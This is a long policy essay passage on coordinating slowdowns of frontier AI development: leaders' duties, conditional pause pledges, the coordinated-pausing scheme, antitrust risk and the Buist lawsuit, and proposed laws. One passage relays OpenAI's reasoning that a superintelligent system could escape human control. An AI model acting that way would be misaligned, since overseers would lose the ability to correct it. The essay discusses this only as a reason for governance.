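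The suspicion is partly correct, and Amodei is open about the aim. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" through measures such as withholding advanced chips. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." In a separate policy paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028." These aims do not make him wrong about the danger, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept the plan as neutral.

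KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to computing power. President Trump, by contrast, called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

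Beijing and Trump were worried about different versions of the plan. China gains if only American companies slow down, but the United States probably keeps its lead if companies in both countries slow down and the chip controls stay. A proposal that covers both stages should state who slows down at each stage and by how much.

Leading and trailing developers both arouse suspicion when they propose restraint, so the risk of being misread does not excuse either from proposing it, though it does affect what they need to offer.

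### A monopolist's offer in 1946

The United States faced this problem when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that only an international agreement could provide security against an arms race after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

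Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he spoke of the "heavy obligations upon us" that came from possessing the bomb and the means of producing it. He therefore accepted that the leading country had a special duty.

1. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest.
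2. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and none of the five great powers could use its United Nations veto to protect a violator.
3. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.
4. It would share enough information at first for others to understand its proposals. Further disclosures would wait until the treaty was ratified and the authority existed.

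Within a week, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, quotes its main terms: a ban on producing and using atomic weapons, and the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted inspectors and given up its veto on atomic violations while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs without the system of inspection and punishment that Baruch wanted in place first. Baruch argued that a country needs "more than words" before it gives up a winning weapon, and the Soviet Union could have made a similar argument about its secrecy.

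The episode is weak evidence that a fairer sequence would have worked. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, indicates that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. But the episode does show that the leading party can sincerely acknowledge its duty and still make an offer that requires its rival to trust it for years.

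### A lead that lasts seven weeks

An AI company cannot expect to lead for years, as American officials in 1946 could expect their country to. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top position on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, it changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

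The figure is for models, and a company may keep the lead longer than any of its models does because it can release a better one itself. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after its GPT-5.4 Pro and scored higher. It can also be unclear which company is ahead. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with uncertainty ranges of several points that overlap almost completely.

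The leading model changed 17 times in a little over two years. If only its developer had to propose restraint, a company could lose that duty while its lawyers were still reviewing the draft proposal. Two companies with nearly equal scores could each claim the other was ahead, and a company just behind the leader could wait quietly for someone else to go first.

Countries' positions are steadier than companies'. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The idea of a leader's duty therefore suits the United States government better than it does any single company.

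### A shared duty with larger shares

Climate negotiators faced a similar question and gave every country a duty to act, but not an equal one. Under Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities," so developed countries "should take the lead." The preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and then-current emissions.

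The convention thus relies on what a country has contributed to the problem and what it can do about it. These are better grounds for dividing the duty among developers than a company's current rank, because neither changes much in seven weeks. If a rival overtakes a developer that spent years speeding up the race, that developer has still contributed to the problem, and it keeps its money, staff and access to officials.

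A company's rank can also be a poor guide to what it can do. By Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. xAI was not in front, but a company with that much computing power can speed up the race considerably and has the resources to help slow it down.

Anthropic's policy framework, published in June 2026, bases duties on a developer's size. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small companies, but a strong competitor can fall below a fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained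 V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and that model scored almost the same as GPT-5. Anthropic proposes to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities.

A fair division of the work might be for every developer near the frontier to publish the limits it would accept and answer its rivals' proposals promptly, since this is a small burden. The richer companies would also pay for technical drafting and lend staff to governments. Any company that discovers a new danger would report it immediately, whatever its rank. If some developers will act only after others have, the most willing company may need to go first, even if it is in third place.

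### What a leader's offer must contain

A leader's offer of restraint is more than a bid to stay ahead if the leader would accept the same terms if it were in second place. The table breaks this test into four questions and applies them to the Baruch Plan and to Amodei's proposals of September and November 2026.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leader give something up before its rivals have complied? | Very little. It would share some information but keep making bombs until the controls worked | Yes, on evaluators, which Anthropic accepted at once |
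| Do the terms stop the leader from extending its lead? | Only at the end | Yes, if the law includes a waiting period |
| Can rivals change the terms? | Baruch invited other plans but insisted on removing the veto | American companies can respond to an "early outline"; China had no part in drafting it |
| Does the leader say when its one-sided advantages would end? | Yes, after the controls took effect | No, the chip controls would stay |

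The waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. Suppose one company finishes a model 49 days before its rival finishes an equally capable one, and each has to wait 60 days. The leader can start using its model for AI research on day 60 and the rival on day 109, so the leader keeps its 49-day lead. Without the rule, the leader could have started on day 0 and pulled further ahead. Giving up that chance is a real concession, though a smaller one than a laggard would want.

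Amodei's proposals are weakest on the last question. To answer Lee's question, an offer to China would need to state which chip controls the United States would relax and what proof of Chinese restraint it would require first. Anthropic cannot relax the controls itself, but it can ask the government to make that offer. If Anthropic believes the controls must stay whatever China does, it should say so and offer China something else of value.

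The test is easier to apply to American companies because the lead changes hands so quickly. Once a company has published its terms, observers can compare what it asks for while leading with what it asks for after a rival passes it. If it supports a waiting period while it leads but wants an exemption for companies that are catching up once it falls behind, its rivals were right to be suspicious.

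## Wording a promise to hold back if others do

A developer that has published the limits it would accept still has to say when it would start keeping them. If it will not start alone, it can make a conditional commitment, which is a public promise to hold back if other named developers do the same. Such a promise is useful only if a rival can tell from it what would oblige the developer to stop.

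A complete promise specifies who must join, what they stop doing, what triggers the restraint and how long it lasts, what counts as proof, and who decides whether the others have met the condition. The best-known texts do not specify most of these terms.

### The texts

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise commits only OpenAI to give way, whereas a mutual pause would bind both developers.

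Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that, regardless of what rivals did, it would never train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company scrapped that commitment in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to every developer. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." A recommendation to everyone becomes a conditional commitment only if the company also promises to follow it once the others do.

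Four months later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark came closer to such a commitment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If developers had systems for verifying one another's restraint, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

At Davos, Hassabis agreed to "advocate" a pause, answering "I think so" to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reproduces the exchange. Advocating a pause is a weaker commitment than promising that Google would take part. Protesters in 2025 and 2026 asked chief executives to promise simply that they would stop if the others did. A chief executive can answer yes or no, but a yes would still leave open what would trigger the pause, what would count as proof and how long the pause would last.

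| Part of the promise | OpenAI's Charter | Anthropic's June essay | Hassabis at Davos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | One project that is ahead and that OpenAI trusts | Several developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Every big AI company, and then "the whole world" |
| What stops | Competition with that project | Frontier development, wholly or partly | Work on bigger models |
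| Trigger | For example, a better-than-even chance of success within two years | None yet | None |
| Proof | None | Each developer can verify that the others have stopped | None |
| End | None | None yet | When regulation and society have had time to catch up |
| Judge | Case-by-case agreements | None yet | None |

### Who must join

Chang had asked about companies, but Hassabis went on to make his condition stricter, saying that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

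Amodei's list at the same conference was much shorter. If the United States stopped selling chips to its geopolitical adversaries, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Anthropic's June essay again required several countries to take part, without naming any. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in it. He thinks a pause would also need the companies that design and manufacture chips, since nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply chain.

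A drafter should name the companies whose restraint the promise depends on. Otherwise, a company that wants to keep racing can always point to another developer that has not joined. Because a list of names goes out of date, the promise could add any company whose best model scores within a stated distance of the top score on an agreed index, with a review every six months.

### What stops, and what triggers it

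A promise to "slow down" gives rivals few specifics to match. On November 30, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The blog Tech Trenches noted that the statement contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A rival that wanted to accept would therefore not know which training run to cancel.

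The example trigger in OpenAI's Charter is a forecast, and forecasters disagree. At Davos, Amodei thought AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields might be one to two years away, while Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Several laboratories might already have met the Charter's condition on Amodei's estimate, but none had on Hassabis's.

Expected harm is another possible trigger. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October 2026. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These thresholds are clear, but officials could have acted only when a disaster was close.

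In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed using test results instead. The scheme has five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering flaws in software or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and publishes no related research.
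3. The other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. The others take similar precautions where they need them.
5. Work resumes only once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Companies can sign up to this even if they disagree about whether AI is advancing too fast, because they only have to agree on which result would be alarming. The third step also helps when the leading company discovers a danger first. If its rivals are seven weeks behind, they stop before they reach the same capability.

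Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The public, with help from whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
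| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing," a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, ranks voluntary pausing last among its options and calls for a legal requirement eventually. Until then, it favors having developers hire the same auditor, which it considers useful and achievable. A contract between developers could carry antitrust risk, and a company might pay the penalty for breaking it and carry on. The paper also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make a promise to pause a condition of membership.

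The scheme doesn't define how bad a result must be to count as a failure or which models are "similar," and both are hard to define. Alaga and Schuett also saw that a company might trigger a pause to protect its lead or to catch up. Even honest companies could keep refining their methods on small models during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. The proposed remedies include open testing, protection for whistleblowers and limits on research during the pause. None of this has a track record, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that the expected benefits rested on plausible reasoning rather than evidence.

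Parts of the scheme have since appeared without the part that connects them. Companies published "if-then commitments," which resemble the second step because they state what a company will do if its own model becomes dangerous. Karnofsky (2024) described these commitments as often vague and explicitly preliminary in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. ARC Evals, the only organization that Alaga and Schuett thought ready to serve as mutual auditor, became METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

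The third step is still missing. OpenAI's training delay in September followed a failure by one of its own models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Neither company was responding to a failed test at the other. Amodei's five principles for legislation, listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would let authorities block a dangerous model but do not provide for stopping a second company's similar one.

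### Proof, duration and the judge

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." They specified none of these, although they promised research on the systems a pause would need.

The condition about proof delays the obligation further, because Anthropic would owe restraint only after someone had built a way to verify that developers around the world had stopped. Anthropic intends to help build it, but a company that controls part of that work can delay its own obligation by doing little of it. The essay also concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

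A drafter could reverse the burden of proof, so that each signatory would hold back from an agreed date and could resume if credible evidence appeared that another was cheating. The restraint could then begin with today's methods of checking. But the promise would also be easier to exploit. It therefore suits a pause of weeks better than one of years, since a cheat would have less time to gain a lead.

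Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a useful model for the length of a pause, because the responsible agency could extend it. A fixed first term reassures companies that they are not agreeing to stop forever, and letting an outsider decide whether to extend it prevents the most impatient company from ending the pause for everyone.

The promise should also state how its author can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the assist clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the clause, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so a rival could not tell whether the promise stood. Karnofsky argues that early commitments should change often as companies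 learn. He is probably right about technical details, but a promise that others rely on needs a notice period, and nobody should be able to withdraw during a pause.

Whoever judges whether rivals are complying needs a deadline. A company that judges for itself can delay its own restraint by repeatedly finding its rivals' evidence inadequate, and an outside judge who takes six months to rule could cause the same delay.

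### Five willing labs that never start

Even clear and sincere promises can leave everyone waiting. Suppose that five labs will each pause once a certain number of the others have paused. In the first column of the table, lab A will pause without waiting for any of the others. In the second, A is slightly more cautious about pausing, and the other four labs are unchanged.

| Lab | Others who must pause first | The same, with a more cautious A |
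|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, A's pause leads the other four to pause one after another, as in the earlier example of conditional Kantians. In the second case, A and B each wait for one other lab to pause, so nobody starts. Yet a pause by all five would meet every lab's condition, because each would see four others holding back. An outsider who saw all five racing could easily conclude that none of them was willing to pause.

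The labs can fix this by counting how many others have promised to pause instead of how many have already paused. Each lab signs a pledge that states how many others it needs, and a third party collects the pledges and finds the largest group in which every member's number is met. In a group of *k* labs, each member has *k* − 1 others, so no member's number can be higher than *k* − 1. With the more cautious A, the largest such group is all five labs. The pledge takes effect for all of them at the same moment, so no lab has to go first.

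A smaller joint start would also work here. If A and B paused together, each would have the one partner it needs, and C, D and E would follow in turn. So it is worth testing Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out, even though two companies are a small part of the industry.

Anthropic said in June that it would pause if others "also did so," which could mean either at the same time or beforehand. If all five developers made the same promise, they could keep it either by pausing together or by all continuing to race. Only a common starting date for the pause would rule out racing.

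Now suppose E refuses to pause under any circumstances. A, B, C and D still form a group in which each has three partners, which is enough even for D, the most demanding of them. But if each of the four had required all the other developers to pause, E's refusal would have released all four from their promises.

### The charge that such promises are empty

Critics of these conditional pledges point to the case in which the other developers never all agree. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Nonzero similarly complained that Hassabis's answer was easy to give because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*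 that he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down.

ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* goes further and calls the vagueness deliberate. The group, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI reassure people who fear AI while promising their investors acceleration. Whatever the motive, readers understood Anthropic's offer in different ways. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the essay as a call on laboratories to slow down or pause. ControlAI is right that the essay made no such call, since Anthropic asked only for the option to slow down or pause.

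Commenters on the forum LessWrong defended Anthropic in replies to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. One wrote that wanting the option of a later pause is a clear and reasonable goal for people who do not want a pause now. Another pointed out that Anthropic had made one explicit commitment, to organize conversations about coordination and publish the results, but he conceded that this was much weaker than a commitment to pause. These replies show that Anthropic did not contradict itself, but they do not identify an offer that rivals could accept.

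The charge that such promises are empty is strongest when they require every rival to join. Suppose each of four rivals is 80 percent likely to join and decides independently. All four will join only about 41 percent of the time, but at least three will join about 82 percent of the time. Allowing for one refusal therefore doubles the chance that the company will have to hold back.

A promise to hold back if others do involves no sacrifice until another developer accepts it, but can then have serious consequences for the developer that made it. If OpenAI met Anthropic's terms and Anthropic kept going, the breach would be public, and Anthropic's staff, customers and regulators could hold it to account. But this works only if the terms are specific enough for OpenAI to know that it has met them.

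The following draft, with invented terms, shows how Anthropic might word a promise that one stubborn rival could not cancel.

> For 90 days, we will not start a training run larger than our largest so far, and we will not use our newest model to make later ones more capable. The period begins at noon on the tenth day after any three of Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI sign this promise. If only one or two sign within six months, only the limit on using our newest model will apply, starting at the same hour for all signatories. An auditor the signatories have named in advance will rule within 14 days on any complaint of cheating, and may extend the period once. We will ask Congress to bind any company that refuses. We will give six months' notice before withdrawing, and we will not withdraw during a pause.

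Because the limit is smaller for a smaller group, a refusal reduces the restraint without ending it. The clause about Congress gives the company something to do about whoever refuses, so it cannot just use the refusal as an excuse. An auditor would still have to define the size of a training run and decide which research makes a model more capable.

A low threshold can do harm if the company that stays out is the least careful and close to the front. A pause by the other four might then hand it the lead, as in the earlier example of three willing labs. A developer may therefore have an honest reason to insist that a particular rival take part. It should name that rival, explain why restraint by the rest would do more harm than good, and say whether a smaller limit would still be worth keeping without that rival.

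## Choosing between a private agreement and public rules

If a developer and three rivals signed a promise like the draft above, their customers in the United States could sue them for agreeing to limit what they build. A developer can also seek mutual limits through a standards body, a voluntary accord with the government, a national law or a treaty.

### Five channels compared

| Channel | Speed | Reach over outsiders | Enforcement | Legitimacy | Exit |
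|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact among companies | Days to months | None | Publicity, or contract penalties if the contract is legal | Low, because companies decide on risks that others bear | Easy |
| Standards body | Months to years | Only if customers or governments insist on its standards | Loss of membership or certification | Depends on who has a vote | Fairly easy |
| Voluntary accord with a government | Weeks to months | None | Publicity and political pressure | Moderate, since elected leaders take part but no legislature votes | Easy |
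| National law | Often years | Every company within the country's jurisdiction | Fines and court orders | High, if legislators decide freely | Hard |
| Treaty | Usually years | Companies in every country that joins | Each government enforces it at home | High, if legislatures ratify it | Hard for a company, though its government can withdraw |

Voluntary agreements are much faster than legislation. Altman accepted embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's September essay, and six companies signed an accord at the White House 17 days after the essay. A bill could easily take two years to get through Congress. At the rate Epoch AI recorded up to June 2026, the leading model would change about 15 times in that period.

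Only a law can bind a company that refuses to join a private agreement. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), this is why Amodei thinks self-policing is not enough. He cites aviation and pharmaceuticals, where one company that breaks the rules can endanger the public even if most are careful.

A company that fears making a mistake will more readily join a private agreement if it can leave easily. Easy exit becomes a weakness once restraint starts to cost money. A developer can pursue both a private agreement and public rules, and a pact that it could abandon in a month may still be useful while legislators work on a bill.

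### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade.

1. Two or more separate companies made an agreement. It can be informal, but companies that each decide independently to slow down have not made one, even if they were watching each other.
2. The agreement restrains trade unreasonably.
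3. It affects interstate or foreign commerce, as any agreement about products sold nationwide would.

A private plaintiff must also have suffered from the loss of competition, for instance by paying more or getting a worse product.

Most disputes are about the second point. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a coordinated pause this way, because agreements to limit output are a standard example of a *per se* violation. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

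The risk depends on how the pause is designed, and Felstead assesses the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each company decides for itself. A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

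Features that make a private pause dependable, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. The draft promise in the previous section has this problem because it names the rivals, sets a common starting time and provides for an auditor. A developer could reduce the legal risk by making the start depend on legal authorization as well as on its rivals' signatures. It could also send the same terms to Congress as a draft bill.

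A good motive may not protect a private agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Act is based on the premise that competition produces better results, so companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their industry is too dangerous.

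Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses that follow a failed test. A company would probably do better to argue that shared tests benefit competition by helping customers compare products, though that argument suits common testing much better than an agreed speed limit.

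The possible damages are large because successful plaintiffs receive three times their loss. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an arrangement that a court would eventually have allowed.

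### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, but not Meta, in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their claim that these direct competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

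The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable. Their central claim, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

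They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

The plaintiffs object to the companies handling AI safety through private agreements. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

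The public replies to Amodei are fairly weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman accepted evaluators, but companies can do that without slowing down. Hassabis approved of the general direction, and Musk expected research to continue. The plaintiffs have better evidence from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. How much this helps them depends on what the companies were working on, because sharing methods for testing models is much easier to defend than agreeing on a timetable for training them.

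Evidence that none of the companies slowed down would help them in court, but it would also support critics who doubt that they ever meant to.

SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and take them to arbitration. On October 27, the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge has since denied SpaceXAI's request to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, November 16, 2026). The ruling keeps the four defendants together but does not decide whether they had an unlawful agreement.

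### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate discussions between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman said two days after the essay appeared that OpenAI would go ahead without holding off for a new law or for any exemption from the antitrust rules.

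The plaintiffs in Buist use both statements, treating the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If a court accepted the first inference, companies would have a reason not to ask whether their plans were lawful.

Altman's position is defensible for much of what a developer might do. A company needs no waiver to admit evaluators, delay its own training or publish the limits it would accept. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine also allows competitors to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The Justice Department can review a planned arrangement and state whether it currently intends to sue.

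Felstead thinks policymakers already have most of the tools they need. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work. He opposes giving AI laboratories a general antitrust exemption.

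Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are more hostile and call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse." They still want AI safety talks, and propose a way to structure them until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Suspicion of an exemption is reasonable. Companies that can lawfully discuss when to train their next models can also learn when to expect competition, and vague limits would make it hard to tell which purpose a discussion served. This is a reason to draft the exemption carefully, but it doesn't prove that the companies asked for it in bad faith.

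A waiver from the executive branch would also protect the companies less than Amodei's wording suggests. Federal agencies can decline to sue, but they cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could remove that risk, and if it has to act anyway, it could write the limit itself instead of letting competitors agree on one. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

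A short antitrust exemption might pass sooner than a full safety law. It should expire on a fixed date, cover only named safety subjects, and require officials at the meetings and a public record afterwards. Until it passes, a developer has a fair excuse for not signing a private agreement to limit the speed of development, but not for failing to propose a public limit or lobby for one.

### The public rules the companies propose

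The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 could begin its pre-release tests under existing law, because each company would still choose its own speed. If a body run by competitors told them all to slow down, the instruction would look much like an agreement between them to pause, so the power to coordinate a slowdown should come from a statute. Pre-release tests would also come too late to catch a model that its developer is already using internally to build the next one.

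Amodei wanted the government involved earlier. In June, he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, he set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News.

1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
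2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they have approved, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies to any model that is much more capable than earlier ones.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they do not, the authorities can block their training or deployment.

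The fourth principle comes closest to a speed limit. Amodei compares its waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop," as quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The narrow exceptions to the waiting period for safety and alignment work would need careful drafting, because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

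The second and fifth principles both let officials stop a model. Under the second, officials respond to what they find in a particular model, whereas the fifth sets standards in advance, so a company can plan for them and knows that its rivals face the same ones.

The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." They reason that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be how well people can monitor the model.

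OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so two laboratories can easily get scores that aren't comparable.

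OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign, but a law that used it as the main trigger for a limit would need a public test run by someone other than the developer.

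InfoCom also notes that OpenAI's text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three years earlier, was more specific. It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and it raised the possibility of an agreed cap on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

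Amodei's principles are therefore closer to binding rules than the other two proposals, although he calls them an early outline. Critics quoted by Common Dreams want stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and some safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

### What the White House Accord requires

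Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

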